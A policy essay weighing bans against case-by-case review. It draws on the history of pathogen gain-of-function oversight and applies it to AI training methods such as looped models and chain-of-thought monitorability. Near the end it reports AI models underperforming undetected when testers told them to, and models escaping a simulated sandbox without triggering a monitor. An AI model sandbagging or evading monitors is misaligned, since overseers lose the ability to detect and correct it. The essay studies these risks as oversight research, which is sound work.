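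Errors may also be correlated. If all reviewers rely on the same test, for example, and there is a 10% chance that it cannot detect the danger at all, the average miss rate is still 10%. But if five of 100 proposals are harmful, reviewers have a 10% chance of approving all five and otherwise catch them all. If their errors were independent, there would be a 41% chance of approving at least one harmful project and almost no chance of approving all five. Shared errors are worse if society could cope with one accident but not with five at once. If a single accident would be fatal, independent errors are worse, because they make at least one accident much more likely.

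Real officials wouldn't know most of these numbers. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt that any such assessment of pathogen experiments can be reliable, because data are missing and people's tolerance of risk is subjective. Others answer that many fields assess risks with incomplete data. They have a point, since even rough figures can show how good reviewers would have to be. If reviewers would have to catch 99% of harmful projects, officials can see a problem without a precise estimate of the reviewers' ability.

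### The safer-alternative test in pathogen research

US policy on pathogen research already includes a formal test of marginal benefit. The US health department's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covers projects likely to involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more contagious or more harmful. A project must meet eight criteria before the department will fund it, and reviewers must recommend against funding if they find that it fails any of them.

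Under the third criterion, the potential benefits to society must justify the risks. Under the fourth, there must be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that would address the same question with less risk. The wording comes from guidance the White House science office issued in January 2017 (OSTP, 2017).

The phrase "equally efficacious" makes the fourth criterion rather lenient. In the calculation above, an alternative that supplies 7 of 10 units isn't equally efficacious, so the fourth criterion wouldn't stop the riskier project. The third might, but only if reviewers count just the 3 units that the safer alternative wouldn't supply, and the criterion's wording doesn't require this. If they count all 10, they will approve a type of project that loses 3.72 units on average.

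The words "same question" leave a second gap, because applicants choose the question. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of these experiments argue that no other method can conclusively prove that a natural virus could become capable of causing a human pandemic. If an applicant chooses that question, there is no alternative by definition. Critics point to universal vaccines, antiviral drugs and faster vaccine production, which would protect people without answering that question.

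The federal advisory board on biosecurity proposed in a draft that reviewers look instead for other "scientifically sound" ways "of obtaining the benefits sought" (NSABB, 2022). This test would be much harder for applicants to pass, since a vaccine programme would count as an alternative to an experiment. But the proposed wording doesn't specify how much of the benefit an alternative must provide.

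Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, treats acceptability as a matter of degree rather than setting a pass mark. A risky study is more acceptable the more confident people can be that no less risky research would be equally beneficial. This suits the weighing of benefits better, because marginal benefit also varies by degree. But it makes the outcome harder for applicants to predict, as flexible standards usually do.

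It is hard to judge how well the test has worked. HHS says its reviewers found no safer method that was equally effective for the two projects they approved under the framework. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the department didn't publish the reviewers' assessments, so outsiders cannot see which alternatives they considered.

The ability to check for safer alternatives can be the main reason to prefer review to a ban. Suppose that half of all proposals have a good alternative and would add only 3 units of benefit over it, while the other half have none and would add 10. Reviewers who ignore alternatives and miss 10% of harmful projects lose 1.06 units per proposal on average. If they refuse every project that has a good alternative, they gain 0.3 units per proposal, even if each refusal takes as much work as a full review. A ban cannot separate the two groups unless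 legislators can describe them in advance.

### What does recurrent depth gain?

To apply the test to a looped model, reviewers need to know what the loop adds. *SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that reusing layers saves storage, not calculation. This casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) report that recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient because they need less computing power for each prompt.

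A saving per prompt has to come from somewhere else. In a technical commentary on Astra, Raschka suggests that a model that makes more passes may need to write fewer intermediate steps. He adds that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. If he is right about the source of the saving, part of the loop's benefit comes from writing down less reasoning, which is what overseers object to. No design could then keep that part of the benefit and avoid the harm.

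Researchers have measured the gains in small models, with mixed results. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared dense models, which use all their parameters for every fragment of text. Their 116 training runs covered models that went through the repeated block one, two, four or eight times, with the same total number of layer computations in each. They found that a looped model performs like an ordinary one with this many parameters:

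*N*(effective) = *N*(used once) + *r*^0.46 × *N*(looped)

Here *r* is the number of passes. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it has no benefit. With an exponent of 0.46, running the looped block four times is about as good as making it 1.9 times larger, but it takes four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, yet training it took as much computation as training an ordinary model with a billion. For a developer with enough memory, the marginal benefit of this loop is negative.

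Loops do better in mixture-of-experts models, the type that most leading developers now use. Each layer of such a model holds many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. *SMELT* ran the middle half of the layers twice, then made the layers narrower and added experts so that the looped models nearly matched ordinary ones in parameters, calculations per fragment and memory needs. The looped models reached the same quality with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation, and the largest had 54 billion parameters.

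Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained a looped model with 20 billion parameters that outperformed an ordinary one with 30 billion in about the same training time. The looped model did roughly 42% more calculation, but it had fewer layers to store, which freed memory and let the chips process larger batches more efficiently. At Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, matched an ordinary model's reasoning scores with a looped one less than half its size, using the same training computation. Their looped model needed more computation for each answer, whereas Fortune described a saving.

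None of these results shows that the loop itself produced the gain. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoopTitan* by changing an ordinary 12-layer model into a looped one step by step, adding the loop last. The model just before that last step had 18 layers, each run once with its own parameters, and it performed as well as the looped model. When they allowed extra computation, a deeper ordinary model got 90.2% of the gain from looping.

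The whole looped recipe lowered the prediction penalty by about 0.6% under one common training algorithm and 0.3% under another. Switching from the first algorithm to the second lowered it by 2.4% without any loop. The better algorithm is a partial substitute for the loop, so a company that tested the recipe with the weaker algorithm would report about twice the gain it would find with the better one.

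Some of the evidence conflicts. In the *SMELT* experiments, an ordinary 18-layer model did slightly worse than a 12-layer one. Tian and colleagues found that it did better, and they call the discrepancy unexplained. Their largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so the loop may matter more in frontier models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also describes the controlled comparisons as mixed. It finds no established advantage over dense models when developers choose both model size and the amount of data to make the best use of computing power.

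The 18-layer alternative is as deep as the looped model, so it is equally effective but no safer, which meets only half of the test. If a ban on loops led companies to switch to it, they would lose little performance, but overseers would gain little readable reasoning.

A cap on depth requires a different comparison, with a shallower model. The small experiments suggest a real but modest loss, on the order of the 0.3% to 0.6% prediction penalty. They also suggest that a cap could allow a few passes and forbid dozens with little loss in performance. *SMELT* and *Loop the Loopies!* both settled on two passes, and Chen and colleagues fitted a curve on which each further pass adds less and the total gain approaches a limit. These studies provide little evidence about very long unwritten reasoning in a frontier model, which is the case that worries critics most.

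### The monitorability tax

Delaney, Guest and Araujo use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall burden on a developer of keeping a model's reasoning readable enough to monitor. Their 2025 paper *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), weighs this tax against the benefits to society.

A company may refuse to keep its models' reasoning readable even when all companies would be much better off if every one of them did. Suppose that there are five rivals, and that each one that keeps its models' reasoning readable loses 10 units (the tax) but improves safety by an amount worth 4 units to each of the five. A company that does this alone loses 10 units and gains 4, but if all five do it, each loses 10 and gains 20. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem and consider voluntary agreements,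 domestic policy and international agreements as solutions. Which of these is necessary depends on the size of the tax, since a company has more to gain by breaking an agreement when the tax is high.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a family of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold. It tested how well a monitor could predict each model's behaviour at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, using the smaller model required more computation for each answer and slightly reduced capability.

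A smaller or shallower model that writes more is the kind of alternative the test calls for, because it is safer and nearly as good. Reviewers could ask a company with a looped model to compare it with such a model. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability mainly on mathematics, science and coding, and ignored the longer wait for an answer, which users who want an immediate reply would notice.

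Requiring readable reasoning could sacrifice far more efficiency if companies learned to build models that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers. Delaney asked an informal group of technical AI safety researchers how efficient such models would be by the time AI matched people at most intellectual work. Their median estimate was ten times as efficient as models that reason readably, but the answers varied enormously. He thought that models with readable reasoning probably couldn't compete if the alternative was more than about three times as efficient. The tenfold figure is a guess about future designs and is far above any measured result for loops.

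Delaney has also doubted whether preserving readability is a clear win. In 2025 he still leaned towards trying, but he thought the attempt could backfire and was less confident than when he began the paper. One reason was that some of the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model was already hard to decipher, although nobody had replaced its chain of thought with internal numbers. If ordinary training makes reasoning unreadable anyway, the alternative to a loop is less safe than it appears, and society bears the tax for less protection. The worst outcome may be that overseers come to depend on readable reasoning and then lose it when the tax gets too high.

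Two lines of research might lower the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning gives more information about what it does next. In test models that the researchers had made hard to monitor, the method restored much of what a monitor could learn, without using any monitor's verdict in training. It has yet to work on problems that arise naturally in stronger models. A broadly worded ban on training the chain of thought would also block this safety work.

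*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes confining dangerous capabilities to separate modules, so that overseers can see when a model uses them. It suggests that similar approaches carry a penalty of only a few per cent, and that using only some of the modules at a time might offset it. It is too early to count this design as a good alternative to looped models, but if it works at full scale, a regulator could refuse most of them.

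### Who has to show that no alternative exists?

Under the pathogen framework, reviewers can approve a project only if they find that no suitable alternative exists. Nobody can strictly prove this, because there may always be a method no one has thought of. In practice, the result depends on who has to search for alternatives and how much doubt is acceptable.

Suppose again that reviewers miss 10% of harmful projects, and let *q* be the probability that an alternative supplies 7 of the 10 units of benefit. The expected marginal benefit is then 10 − 7*q*, and review is worth 1.6 − 5.32*q*, so review beats a ban only if *q* is below about 30%. This rough calculation suggests that a developer wouldn't have to prove that there is no alternative, but would have to show that one is fairly unlikely. If officials had to prove that an alternative exists before they could refuse a project, they would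 approve many that they should turn down.

Putting the burden on developers is also practical, because they have the chips, the code and the results of their own failed experiments, while a regulator would have to pay for every comparison. However, a developer who wants approval also controls the comparison, and can bias it by spending months adjusting its looped model and very little time on the alternative.

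The *LoopTitan* experiments suggest how a regulator could guard against this. Tian and colleagues tuned the training settings for their looped model and the original ordinary one, then reused those settings for the new alternative, so any advantage from tuning worked against their conclusion. They recorded their predictions in advance and published all 482 runs, including the failures. A regulator could demand the same openness and let outside researchers nominate alternatives. The developer would then have to test at least one model of equal depth without a loop, to show what the loop adds, and one shallower model that writes out more of its reasoning, to show what the developer gives up by keeping the reasoning readable.

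The burden of proof also affects whether anyone develops better alternatives. A company that gets a permit only when no alternative exists has little reason to look for one, and some reason to leave a promising one unfinished. A ban gives it a strong reason to look, because it may use only the alternative. Under case-by-case review, governments would probably have to fund the search for alternatives, an option the Congressional Research Service also raises for risky pathogen research. Expiring permits would help too, since a company would have to make its case again each time someone found a safer method.

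## Expert bodies and the record of pathogen research

The usefulness of a developer's evidence depends on who checks it. In graded review, a panel of experts does this. The panel estimates how likely a project is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, compares the project with other ways of getting the same benefit, and recommends conditions. For example, if a virologist wants to make bird flu spread between ferrets, the panel would estimate the chance that a laboratory worker catches the new virus and passes it on. It would also ask whether the virologist could answer the same question with a weakened strain, and it might insist on a more secure laboratory.

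Most such panels are advisory, so an official can overrule them. The Risky Research Review Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would create a board to vote on whether federal agencies could fund high-risk biological research. The board's decisions would be binding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Estimating a risk is also different from deciding whether to accept it. Virologists have expertise in how viruses spread, but no special authority on how many deaths a discovery is worth. Charles Haas, a specialist in microbial risk, pointed out at a National Academies symposium in March 2016 that a rule based on acceptable risk has to say what level is acceptable, and that policymakers lacked information on where to set it.

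Since the 1970s, US officials have relied on expert panels to oversee biological research, and have tried bans, pauses and graded review.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew, for example, whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to work out how to resume them safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

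The guidelines combined a ban with graded review. They banned several kinds of experiment, including splicing DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, transferring genes for potent toxins and releasing modified organisms into the environment. Other experiments required precautions that increased with the presumed danger. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and also required riskier work to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could partly trade one precaution for the other. For many experiments with primate DNA, they could use either the most secure type of laboratory or a slightly less secure one with weaker bacteria.

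People often cite the guidelines as an example of scientists regulating themselves. In her testimony to a Senate committee, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz (2024) adds that scientists were under heavy pressure to create some oversight or face prohibitions. She used to run the NIH office that administered the guidelines, so she knows the system well but is not neutral about it.

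NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s scientists could apply for special approval for experiments it had once banned. No harm had come to light, and scientists had tested some of the fears directly. In one experiment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

This is probably the best precedent for starting strictly and relaxing as evidence arrives. NIH could amend the guidelines easily because they were conditions on its grants, not a statute, and it has done so dozens of times. It is less clear that the experts judged the risk well. If the technique was fairly safe all along, a careless committee would have had the same record. The early fears were also unusually easy to test, since a few months' work with mice in a sealed laboratory could settle some of them.

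### From the anthrax letters to the 2014 pause

The next major rules were a response to the anthrax attacks of 2001. Congress required licences for the people and laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens. Officials also worried that published research could serve as instructions for a weapon, but Wolinetz recalls that experts spent years failing to agree on how to define such research. Their definitions either covered too many harmless studies or missed some dangerous ones. The eventual compromise covered 15 pathogens and seven types of experiment. The list was easy to apply, but scientists working with any other pathogen could tick a box and ignore the policy.

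Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. People argued at that stage mainly about whether to publish the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, recommended that journals not publish it and later reversed its recommendation.

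In 2014, safety lapses at federal laboratories, including some with anthrax and smallpox, shifted the argument to whether scientists should do such experiments at all. That October the government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought the pause covered. It allowed exceptions for urgent public health needs, including early work to develop animals in which to study MERS.

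During the pause, the advisory board was to recommend a permanent policy, drawing on an independent study of the risks and benefits. NIH awarded the $1.1 million contract for the study to a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which released a 1,001-page draft in December 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

### What Gryphon could estimate

Gryphon broke the risk of an accident into three parts and multiplied them:

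Risk = probability of an infection outside containment × probability that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences

For the first part, the analysts used fault trees, diagrams of how human errors and equipment failures can combine to release a pathogen. For the second, they modelled how many people each infected person would infect and how well public health measures would work. They used epidemic models for the third. Where published data were lacking, they interviewed laboratory staff about details such as how many ferrets they infect.

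The slides in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) compare modified viruses with natural ones. Gryphon found that a flu strain that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would be less risky than the 1918 flu. Some alarming changes mattered much less; resistance to antiviral drugs, for example, made an outbreak worse only in rich countries with large stockpiles of the drugs.

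Gryphon also considered deliberate release. Someone who secretly infects a member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory worker whose employer monitors and isolates staff after an accident. If a deliberate infection happened only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents, so Gryphon advised paying as much attention to security as to safety.

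These were all relative risks. NIH had also asked for absolute risks, and Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* why their firm could not supply them. Human error was the main source of risk. In their model, someone was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, and the study they cite for it concerns animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They had to borrow error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. They also found that the United States had no comprehensive record of accidents in high-containment laboratories, and apparently no count of how many such laboratories were operating.

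### How many deaths per laboratory?

The draft did give one absolute figure, as an illustration. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which studied seasonal flu. It assumed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that these laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, calls the assumption an educated guess, though it has some statistical basis. If the true rate were three infections per 2,000 laboratory-years, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 5%, so three is roughly the highest figure consistent with a record of no infections. This reasoning holds only if laboratories notice and report infections. Klotz doubts that they do, because a researcher who catches flu will usually assume they caught it outside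 work.

Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, used Gryphon's figures to estimate the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on bird flu that spreads through the air between mammals. He started with Gryphon's infection rate of 0.0015 per year and multiplied it by 0.03, because he assumed the same precautions as for SARS. He then multiplied by 0.004, the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, and by the 91 million people who would die if a quarter of the world caught the virus and it killed 5% of them:

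0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 × 91 million ≈ 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year

He argues that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that it expected to kill 16 people a year, and he concludes that governments should ban making and studying these live strains. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Assumption | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
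|---|---|
| Klotz's main estimate | 16.4 |
| No unreported infections in the 100 laboratories | 0 |
| Ten unreported infections instead of three | 55 |
| Infection rate for pandemic flu (0.10) instead of SARS (0.03) | 55 |
| The virus kills 60% of the people it infects, as the official rate for natural H5N1 suggested | 197 |
| An infected worker is 50 times as likely to start a pandemic, as Klotz suspects | 820 |

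Even a reliable figure wouldn't settle whether to allow the research. Suppose, hypothetically, that natural pandemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year. If a year of research cut that toll by 0.01%, it would save 20 lives a year, more than Klotz's 16.4 deaths. Nobody could say whether the research would do that, because Gryphon described its benefits without quantifying them.

Haas would have preferred Gryphon to use the available data, though poor, to put bounds on the absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande themselves concede that the lack of absolute numbers diverted the debate to unresolved questions about how much risk was acceptable.

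They asked for better data, including data from a national system for reporting accidents and near misses. They suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about 0.1% of the budget of the NIH institute for infectious diseases. The advisory board recommended such a database, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did nothing to supply the missing data.

### What the advisory board did with the study

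NSABB (2016) combined Gryphon's results with a review of existing policy, ethical considerations and consultations. The board recommended extra oversight for only a small subset of gain-of-function studies, those likely to produce a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent. This closely matches the combination Gryphon found most dangerous. The relative estimates therefore helped the board decide which experiments needed review, but could not establish how strict the review should be.

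Wolinetz recalls that a small number of scientists wanted a complete ban on funding or on the research itself, while another vocal minority wanted no new oversight. In December 2017 the government chose review, ending the pause and adopting the health department's framework, which includes a test for safer alternatives.

The framework's reviews were secret, which the health department defended as a way to keep grant applications confidential. Another weakness was that no other agency set up such a process. Participants in a 2023 workshop of microbiologists also noted concerns about a conflict of interest when agencies apply the rules to research they fund, according to CIDRAP's *Expert recommendations on gain-of-function research aim to boost safety, transparency*. They still didn't call for a halt to all such studies, because they thought each case needed its own judgement.

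An NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China became especially controversial. Researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat virus and found that the result could infect human cells. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people thought the 2014 pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later framework applied. Someone has to decide that a project needs review before experts estimate its risk, and the review process can fail at that first step.

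### The 2025 order and the 2026 funding ban

The Covid-19 pandemic greatly increased suspicion of pathogen research. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that violators could lose federal life-science grants for five years. The White House argued that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight.

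Critics of the research disagreed about the order. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called it a "major step" (Reason, 2025), but others were disappointed that it didn't ban funding immediately.

The order gave officials 120 days to produce the policy, a deadline of early September 2025. They approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, agencies had suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy. Those projects were to stay suspended while agencies prepared detailed guidance, so the pause continued to block some research that few people considered a pandemic threat.

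The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for a defined class of research and requires review for a wider one. The ban covers work with a biological agent that is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious consequences for society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that merely could lead to such an outcome goes to a single independent review body, which aims to give its recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.

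Several features of the policy respond to earlier failures. It defines the research it covers by outcome instead of by a list of pathogens, so scientists can no longer avoid it by choosing an unlisted pathogen. The single body replaces separate reviews by each funder and must publish an annual report. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work needs no review.

The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Huxiu quotes two scientists who disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In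 *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the broad category for review because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

Lipsitch's doubt seems well founded. Whether a project faces a ban or only a review depends on whether the risk is "substantial", which is the kind of estimate that Gryphon struggled to make. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh the potential for new medicines against the potential harm. If they do this when deciding which projects to ban, the ban will work much like a case-by-case review.

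If they don't, the review body will mainly classify projects. Scientists must submit a plan for keeping their experiments out of the banned class rather than for doing banned experiments safely. An exceptionally valuable but dangerous experiment could never get funding, however good the precautions. Reconstructing the 1918 flu virus is now on the banned list, although the scientists who did it in 2005 later argued that their work had helped people manage the 2009 flu pandemic.

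The ban also has limited reach. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector, and officials would need a new statute to stop it. Purely computational research is also exempt, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's lists of concern. A company can therefore still train an AI model to design new pathogens without breaching the policy. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

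### Could insurers do better than experts?

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose putting a price on the risk that research poses to the public. Funders already know how to compare a project's scientific merit with its cost, and the price would become part of that cost. A law could make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately because they would lose money if they underestimated it, and laboratories could lower their premiums by improving their safety.

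The law would have to make laboratories liable even when nobody could prove negligence. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't show that a specific party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the costs.

The main difficulty is the size of the worst case. If each death costs $10 million, Klotz's estimate of 16.4 expected deaths a year implies an annual premium of $164 million for one laboratory, which would stop almost any project. But the pandemic in his estimate would cause about $910 trillion in damage, which no insurer could pay. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept that liability may need a cap. Klotz puts the chance of a pandemic at 1.8 in 10 million, so with a $10 billion cap the fair premium for that risk would be only $1,800 a year, which almost any laboratory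 could pay without changing its plans.

Insurance has other limits. Insurers might spend more on modelling such rare events than they could earn from insuring so few laboratories. Courts would struggle to trace a terrorist attack to a published paper. Insured laboratories might take less care, and they would be less willing to report near misses unless the law forbade insurers from raising premiums afterwards.

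Alternatively, the government could commission a risk assessment and charge laboratories accordingly. This approach needs no cap and can include deliberate misuse, but it again relies on experts whose estimates could lie anywhere between 0 and 820 deaths. Insurance is more promising for accidents that are small and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. Someone still has to estimate the risk of catastrophes, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that regulators remain essential for these.

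### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI has no equivalent of the pathogen review body, but two companies have given outside assessors internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had access much like its employees'. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

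OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set range of work. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms allow more openness than the health department's framework did, but they may still be too weak for a review of training methods. Most of what a company does to train its models is confidential, so OpenAI could interpret its right to redact broadly and remove what outsiders need to know about a reward or an architecture. An agreed scope could also exclude the training process.

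Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR's staff can only report what they find. They are closer to an advisory body, and there is no official yet to receive their advice. Both companies also chose their evaluators, who may hesitate to criticise a company that could decline to renew their access.

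Because METR is present in both companies, its staff can notice when one is much less careful than the other, but if METR's methods miss a danger, both companies may miss it. Apollo Research helped OpenAI train a model against covert misbehaviour, so it may have to judge methods that it helped develop.

### What carries over from pathogens to AI

The lack of data is less severe for AI in one respect, because an evaluator can run a model through thousands of tests, change one part of its training and test it again. Virologists cannot release a modified virus in a city to see how it spreads, and Gryphon considered it impossible to predict effects in human populations from results in ferrets. But a model, unlike a virus, can behave differently because it is being tested. Astra was able to underperform undetected when testers told it to. AI evaluators also have no past catastrophes from which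 to estimate the chance of one, so their estimates could be as fragile as Klotz's.

The lessons about human error in pathogen research apply almost completely to AI training. Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the training signal, and a review that considered only the company's intended method would have missed the mistake. Ritterson and Casagrande recommend a no-fault system for reporting even minor incidents, like the one the US government set up for aviation after a TWA flight crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. By the mid-2010s the accident rate was about a third of its level in the early 1970s, although other improvements may explain part of the fall. AI companies could share their training errors in the same way, and reviewers would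 learn which mistakes to look for.

The government has controlled pathogen research mainly through funding. NIH could enforce its guidelines and pauses because universities depend on its grants. Leading AI companies don't depend on such grants, so a funding ban would hardly affect them. A review body for AI would need legal powers or the companies' consent, which they could withdraw if a review went badly.

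Slow procedures would do more damage in AI than in pathogen research. The deliberations that began with the 2014 pause took more than three years, and AI developers now release new models every few months. Even the 90 days allowed for each review by the new pathogen body would take up most of the time between releases.

AI experts have also tended to underestimate progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, people with an excellent general forecasting record. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd found that they had reached $100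 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected models to score only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and they had reached 94% by September.

These forecasts were about revenue and capabilities, so they don't measure how well experts judge danger. But if a panel sets conditions for the model it expects and training produces a much more capable one, the safeguards may be too weak. Most experts erred in the same direction, so adding more of them to the panel wouldn't solve the problem. Company leaders forecast progress more accurately, but a regulator can't simply rely on them, because they want their applications approved. A safer approach is to issue short-term permits with conditions tied to measured capabilities, so that a model that exceeds the forecast automatically needs a new review.

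## Harms that are diffuse or hard to specify

An expert panel can estimate the risk of a laboratory accident partly because an accident has a place, a date and a known pathogen. Some harms that critics expect from AI training methods have none of these. Each new version of a model may be slightly harder to monitor than the last, until overseers miss nearly half of all serious misbehaviour. A model may misbehave in a way that no tester imagined. Training a model to please its users may slightly harm each of several hundred million people. One company's decision may weaken a standard that its rivals had kept. A panel that examines one application at a time could estimate each of these harms at close to zero and approve every application.

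### Ten approvals that each look harmless

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the serious misbehaviour by a company's models. The company applies ten times for permission to change its training, and each change cuts the detection rate by 5% of its current level. Reviewers approve every application because each loss is small and the new model is more useful. After ten approvals, the monitor catches about 54% of serious misbehaviour (90% × 0.95¹⁰).

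The last column of the table gives the chance that a model carries out a plan of three separate acts without being caught, if the monitor has an independent chance of catching each act.

| Approvals so far | Misbehaviour caught | Misbehaviour missed | Three-act plan goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 8.1% |
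| 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 9.8% |

Reviewing one case at a time doesn't have to produce this result. If harm rose in proportion to the share of misbehaviour missed, and reviewers weighed exactly the harm each application added, ten sound decisions would produce a sound overall outcome. In practice, reviewers may not be able to detect the loss. With 200 test cases for each model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 6 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 85.5% could easily be chance. Reviewers who compare each model only with its predecessor also lose track of the decline caused by earlier approvals.

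Harm can also grow faster than detection falls. The tenth approval lowers detection by 2.8 points, compared with 4.5 for the first, but adds about eight times as much to the chance that the three-act plan succeeds. A reviewer who looked only at the fall in detection would consider the tenth application the least harmful.

Drug regulators face a version of this problem with trials that only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that hardly works. Medical statisticians call this "biocreep", and the usual remedy is to compare each new drug with the best established treatment.

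The UK institute AISI predicted in May 2026 that oversight of AI would erode. Its report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews. By December, its tests had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the December findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

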